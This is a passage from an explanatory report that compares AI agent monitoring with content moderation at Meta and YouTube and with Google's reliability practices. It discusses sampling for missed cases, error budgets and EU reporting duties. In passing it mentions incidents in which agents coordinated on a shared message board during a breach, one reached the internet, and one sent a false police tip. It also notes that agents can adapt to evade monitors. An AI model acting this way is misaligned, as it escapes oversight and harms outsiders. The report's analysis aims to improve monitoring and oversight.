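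Incident counts also depend on the unit used. The Hugging Face breach was one incident involving 700 agents, and the agents were not independent cases because they shared information and recruited one another. Their tasks were also unusual. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with tasks they can complete might behave very differently.

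Disclosure dates are an equally unreliable guide to trends. Most of these incidents became public between July and October 2026, but this is not good evidence of a sudden deterioration, because Anthropic was searching old transcripts during those months. One of the incidents it found was already more than half a year old.

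## How monitoring at large online platforms compares

Social media companies have long monitored what their users post, and operators of large internet services monitor their own software for faults. Both work at a scale that AI companies are only now reaching with agents. Platforms have published error figures for years, and EU law now requires them to.

### How Meta and YouTube moderate content

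Both companies use a cascade. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explains that software scans a video as soon as a user tries to publish it. The software removes spam and copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected, and sends most other suspicious videos to human reviewers. YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes a similar split between software and people, in which the system acts automatically when it is highly confident.

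Meta ranks posts for human review by how much harm they could do, how quickly they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules (Meta, 2024). Reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them about trivial or harmless posts. An AI company could rank alerts in a similar way, using an agent's permissions where Meta uses a post's spread. An alert about an agent that can write to a live database would then come before one about an agent confined to a sandbox.

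Users can appeal a removal. At YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision looks at the case again, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

Meta is now handing more of this work to newer AI models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the models caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. This comparison doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how much both the models and the reviewers missed.

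### Estimating what the classifiers missed

Meta publishes a proactive rate, the share of removed content that its systems found before any user reported it. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reported that this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and its classifiers found 970 of them first. The proactive rate is 97% whether the platform missed another 100 bad posts or 100,000, because missed posts don't enter the calculation. The rate would also rise if users stopped reporting posts. Guy Rosen, then Meta's head of integrity, acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The same limitation applies to the proactive rate of over 97% for child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026, reported in The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted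 on in India* (2026).

To estimate what they miss, both companies take random samples of views and have reviewers judge the content. Meta defines prevalence as the share of all views that were of violating content, so each post counts in proportion to its views. Rosen gave a figure of 0.05% for hate speech. For the rarest violations, Meta can give only an upper limit, such as 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, which would still allow 400,000 views in every billion. The measurement leaves out private messages.

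YouTube's version is the violative view rate. It was 0.16–0.18% at the end of 2020, according to Firstpost's *YouTube discloses new 'Violative View Rate' metric* (2021). A simple random sample would need about 650,000 views to give a range that narrow, and Google notes that the range doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. The rate omits spam and livestreams, and it depends on YouTube's own rules and judgements. It rose slightly when YouTube tightened its gambling policy in 2025, according to Google's log of changes. When the metric launched, NZ Herald pointed out that the rate may also fall if YouTube judges fewer videos to be violations.

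Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more efficient method that Pinterest uses every day. It samples risky and widely seen content more heavily, then corrects for this in the calculation. Suppose a classifier rates 10,000 of a million views as risky. Reviewers check 1,000 of the risky views and find 100 violations, and check 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one. Each risky view in the sample represents 10 views and each of the others represents 990, so the estimate is:

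100 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,990 violating views, or about 0.2%

A simple random sample of 2,000 views would have contained only about four violations. But the estimate of 1,990 violations is still very uncertain, because about half of it comes from a single violation found among the views that looked safe. Wei (2023) proposed similar sampling to estimate recall. Here the risky group contains about 1,000 of the estimated 1,990 violations, so the classifier's recall is about 50%.

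AI companies could use this method too. OpenAI sends a simple random sample of 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag for further checking. Drawing more of that sample from sessions that scored just below the threshold would probably find more misses for the same effort, as long as some of it still came from very low-scoring sessions.

### When the labels change

Pinterest has a language model label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Experts check the model against examples they labelled themselves, and the labelling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules.

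That separation matters because a change in labelling can look like a change in what users see. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in how Meta trained reviewers and organised their work. In the same document, Meta said its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence.

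In the next figures, the measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, which may well be right. But if the model that labels the sample misses the same images as the model that removes them, measured prevalence falls while users see just as much nudity. Meta could rule this out by having people label part of the same sample. An AI company that uses one model both to monitor transcripts and to check the unflagged ones has the same problem.

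### Meta's mistaken removals

In January 2025, Meta announced that it had been removing too much content and estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. It relaxed some of its rules, ended its US fact-checking programme and directed its automatic systems mainly at severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the US had halved, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

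Meta's removals for hateful conduct also fell, from 7.4 million posts in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. A company that removes half as much will make about half as many mistakes even if its judgement hasn't improved, so precision is a more useful measure than the number of mistakes.

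In December 2025, Meta began publishing precision, the share of removals that were correct, based on samples of removed content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were around 91% and 92%. Nearly one removal in ten worldwide is therefore still wrong, which is at the better end of the January estimate but not a large improvement. The 75% fall doesn't contradict these figures, because it covers only the US and may refer to the number of mistakes rather than their share of removals.

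Meta also reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. People produce hundreds of billions of posts on the two platforms each quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million wrongful removals. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

Meta says the prevalence of violating content stayed largely unchanged as removals fell. Many of the earlier removals may have done little good. Some of the same posts may also no longer have counted as violations under the relaxed rules. Looser rules can make both misses and mistaken removals appear to fall without any change in the detector.

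### What appeals reveal

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users can challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform and then with an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from official data that the largest services that disclosed outcomes reversed 39.1% of appealed decisions in the second half of 2025, with rates of 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube.

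These are not error rates, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals and 100 are wrong. If users appeal 60 of the wrong removals and 90 of the 900 correct ones, the platform should reverse 60 of 150 decisions, or 40%, although only 10% of its removals were mistakes. YouTube's low rate could mean that it is more accurate, that it receives more appeals against correct decisions, or that it is less willing to admit mistakes.

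Independent review removes the last of these problems but not the others. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the Centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It disagreed with 52% of these decisions to remove a post and 63% of those to leave one up, so its cases include both false alarms and misses.

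In 7,378 cases, however, the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Including these defaults, users won 88% of cases. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes such bodies decided in late 2025, and default decisions probably account for much of that figure. Most of the Centre's defaults concerned suspended accounts, and platforms sometimes said they couldn't locate the post that led to the suspension. Outside reviewers of an AI monitor would have the same problem if the company had not kept the transcript.

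### Error budgets and staged release

Service reliability teams monitor their own company's software. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes the company's practice of alerting people mainly to symptoms that users notice, such as failed or slow requests, rather than to possible causes such as a busy processor, which may be harmless. Because a rise in failed requests matters whatever the cause, these alerts can catch faults that nobody predicted, but only after the faults have begun to do harm.

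Google doesn't aim for perfect service. A team agrees on a target, and the permitted shortfall is its error budget. For a target of 99.9% over 30 days:

(1 − 0.999) × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes of complete failure

Partial failures use up the budget more slowly. If 1% of requests fail, the budget lasts three days instead of 43 minutes. Teams can set alerts based on how fast they are using it. For example, losing 2% of the month's budget in one hour corresponds to a failure rate of 1.44%, which is serious enough to wake somebody up. Once a team has used up its budget, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Developers and operators agree on this rule in advance so that they don't argue about it every bad month.

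Staged release makes the budget last longer. The team gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users and compares its failures with those of the old version. If the new version does worse, software automatically restores the old one. Suppose the new version fails on 20% of requests and the software takes 30 minutes to restore the old one. Releasing the new version to everyone would use six minutes of the budget, while releasing it to 1% of users would use less than four seconds.

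A small release can't reveal a fault until something triggers it. Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025 describes one such fault. Engineers had released the faulty code region by region, but it ran only when it met a certain kind of policy record. About two weeks later, a record with blank fields spread around the world within seconds and crashed the program everywhere. Staff found the cause within ten minutes, but one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

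After a serious failure at a large platform, the team writes a review that describes the weaknesses in the system and lists the repairs, without blaming anyone. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach is similar, but it came after the damage. Senior staff might have learned about the agents' message board in time from a review of the June alert.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Content moderation | Service reliability | Monitoring of AI agents |
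|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Hundreds of billions of posts a quarter at Meta | Billions of requests a day at the largest services | Tens of millions of sessions in five months at OpenAI, some very long |
| Worst cases | Too rare to measure precisely | Rare but usually obvious | Rare and possibly hidden |
| Labels | Reviewers often disagree | Mostly clear, since a request succeeds or fails | Often depend on what the user authorised |
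| Who is watched | Users | The company's own software | The company's own model, working for a user |
| Can the watched party adapt? | Yes, over days or weeks | No | Yes, within a session |
| Can the company undo the act? | It can delete a post, but people may have seen it | Often, by restoring the old version | Sometimes, if there is a backup |

AI companies have far fewer cases to monitor than Meta, but an agent's transcript takes a reviewer far longer to judge than a photograph, which may need only seconds. Sampling on Meta's scale is therefore practical only if language models do most of the labelling.

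The rarity of the worst acts causes more trouble. Prevalence and error budgets treat all cases as interchangeable, which is reasonable for failed web requests. But an error budget of 0.1% for ten million agent sessions would permit 10,000 unwanted acts, one of which could delete a live database. Error budgets make sense for minor, reversible mistakes, such as blocking a harmless command.

Error budgets also make sense for the monitoring system itself. A company could decide that its agents may run unmonitored for at most 43 minutes in 30 days, about 0.1% of the time, and stop them once that time is used up. OpenAI's coverage of 99.9% in March 2026 appears to match this target, but its gaps were mainly in custom and local set-ups. An agent in one of those could have gone unmonitored all month, so a company would need to apply the budget to each set-up separately.

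AI monitoring has an advantage over moderation in obtaining labels, because the person who set the task can often say whether an action was acceptable. Letting users override a monitor is a kind of appeal, so the share of alarms they override is subject to the same selection effects as any reversal rate. Users are also poor judges of harm to outsiders. For example, the person who set Claude's web task might never have noticed the false police tip.

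A company has much more control over its own model than a platform has over its users. YouTube can stop an uploader from posting, much as a company can restrict an agent's permissions, but the company can also retrain the agent or replay its session. But copies of one model share flaws, so a fault can appear in thousands of sessions at once, much like the blank record in Google's outage.

The comparison with reliability monitoring is weakest on adaptation, because a server fault doesn't adapt to get around a rollback. Content moderation is a better guide here because spammers and other offenders do change their methods, though agents can change theirs much faster. Replacing an agent also doesn't remove what it has created. If OpenAI had replaced the model during the Hugging Face incident, the new model could still have found the old one's messages on the shared server. Rolling back an agent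 therefore has to include the files, credentials and messages it has created.

Online platforms and AI companies also have different reasons to be open. Customers notice an outage whether or not the operator admits it, and users notice when their posts disappear. When an agent misbehaves inside an AI company, only that company may be able to see it, so outsiders depend much more on what the company chooses or is required to report.

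### Duties to publish and report

The DSA requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, or twice a year for the largest platforms. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Platforms must also submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database.

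Legally required reporting can still produce bad data. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the new reports with 630 million database records from eight platforms and found problems at all eight, which was possible only because the data was public. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the half-year, and half of its records arrived more than a month after the decisions they recorded. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

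The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, also creates duties to monitor and report, but mostly towards authorities:

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA reports | Online platforms | Regular figures on removals, complaints and automated moderation | The public |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A plan and a system for collecting data on performance after release | Authorities, as part of the technical documentation |
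| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A report on each serious incident, normally within 15 days, or within 10 for a death and two for the most widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Tracking and reporting of serious incidents "without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

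Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission can fine providers of these models from 2 August 2026. Articles 72 and 73 apply from that same date to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the two dates for Articles 72 and 73 to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Which date applies to a provider of a high-risk system therefore depends on whether that amendment has become law.

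Many of the agents in the incidents described earlier would fall outside Articles 72 and 73 whatever the date, because general coding work is not on the list of high-risk uses. Article 55 applies to the companies behind the largest models, but it requires them to report only serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The September incident, in which a model reached the internet and OpenAI caught it within minutes, probably would not qualify, although such near misses help show whether monitoring works.

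The AI Act also doesn't require companies to publish how many sessions they monitor, how many alerts prove real or how many cases a random check finds among unflagged sessions. The DSA comes closer by requiring platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. But Wei found the wording loose enough to allow several ways of reporting recall. A similar duty for AI companies would have to define a session, an alert and an unwanted act before anyone could compare the results.
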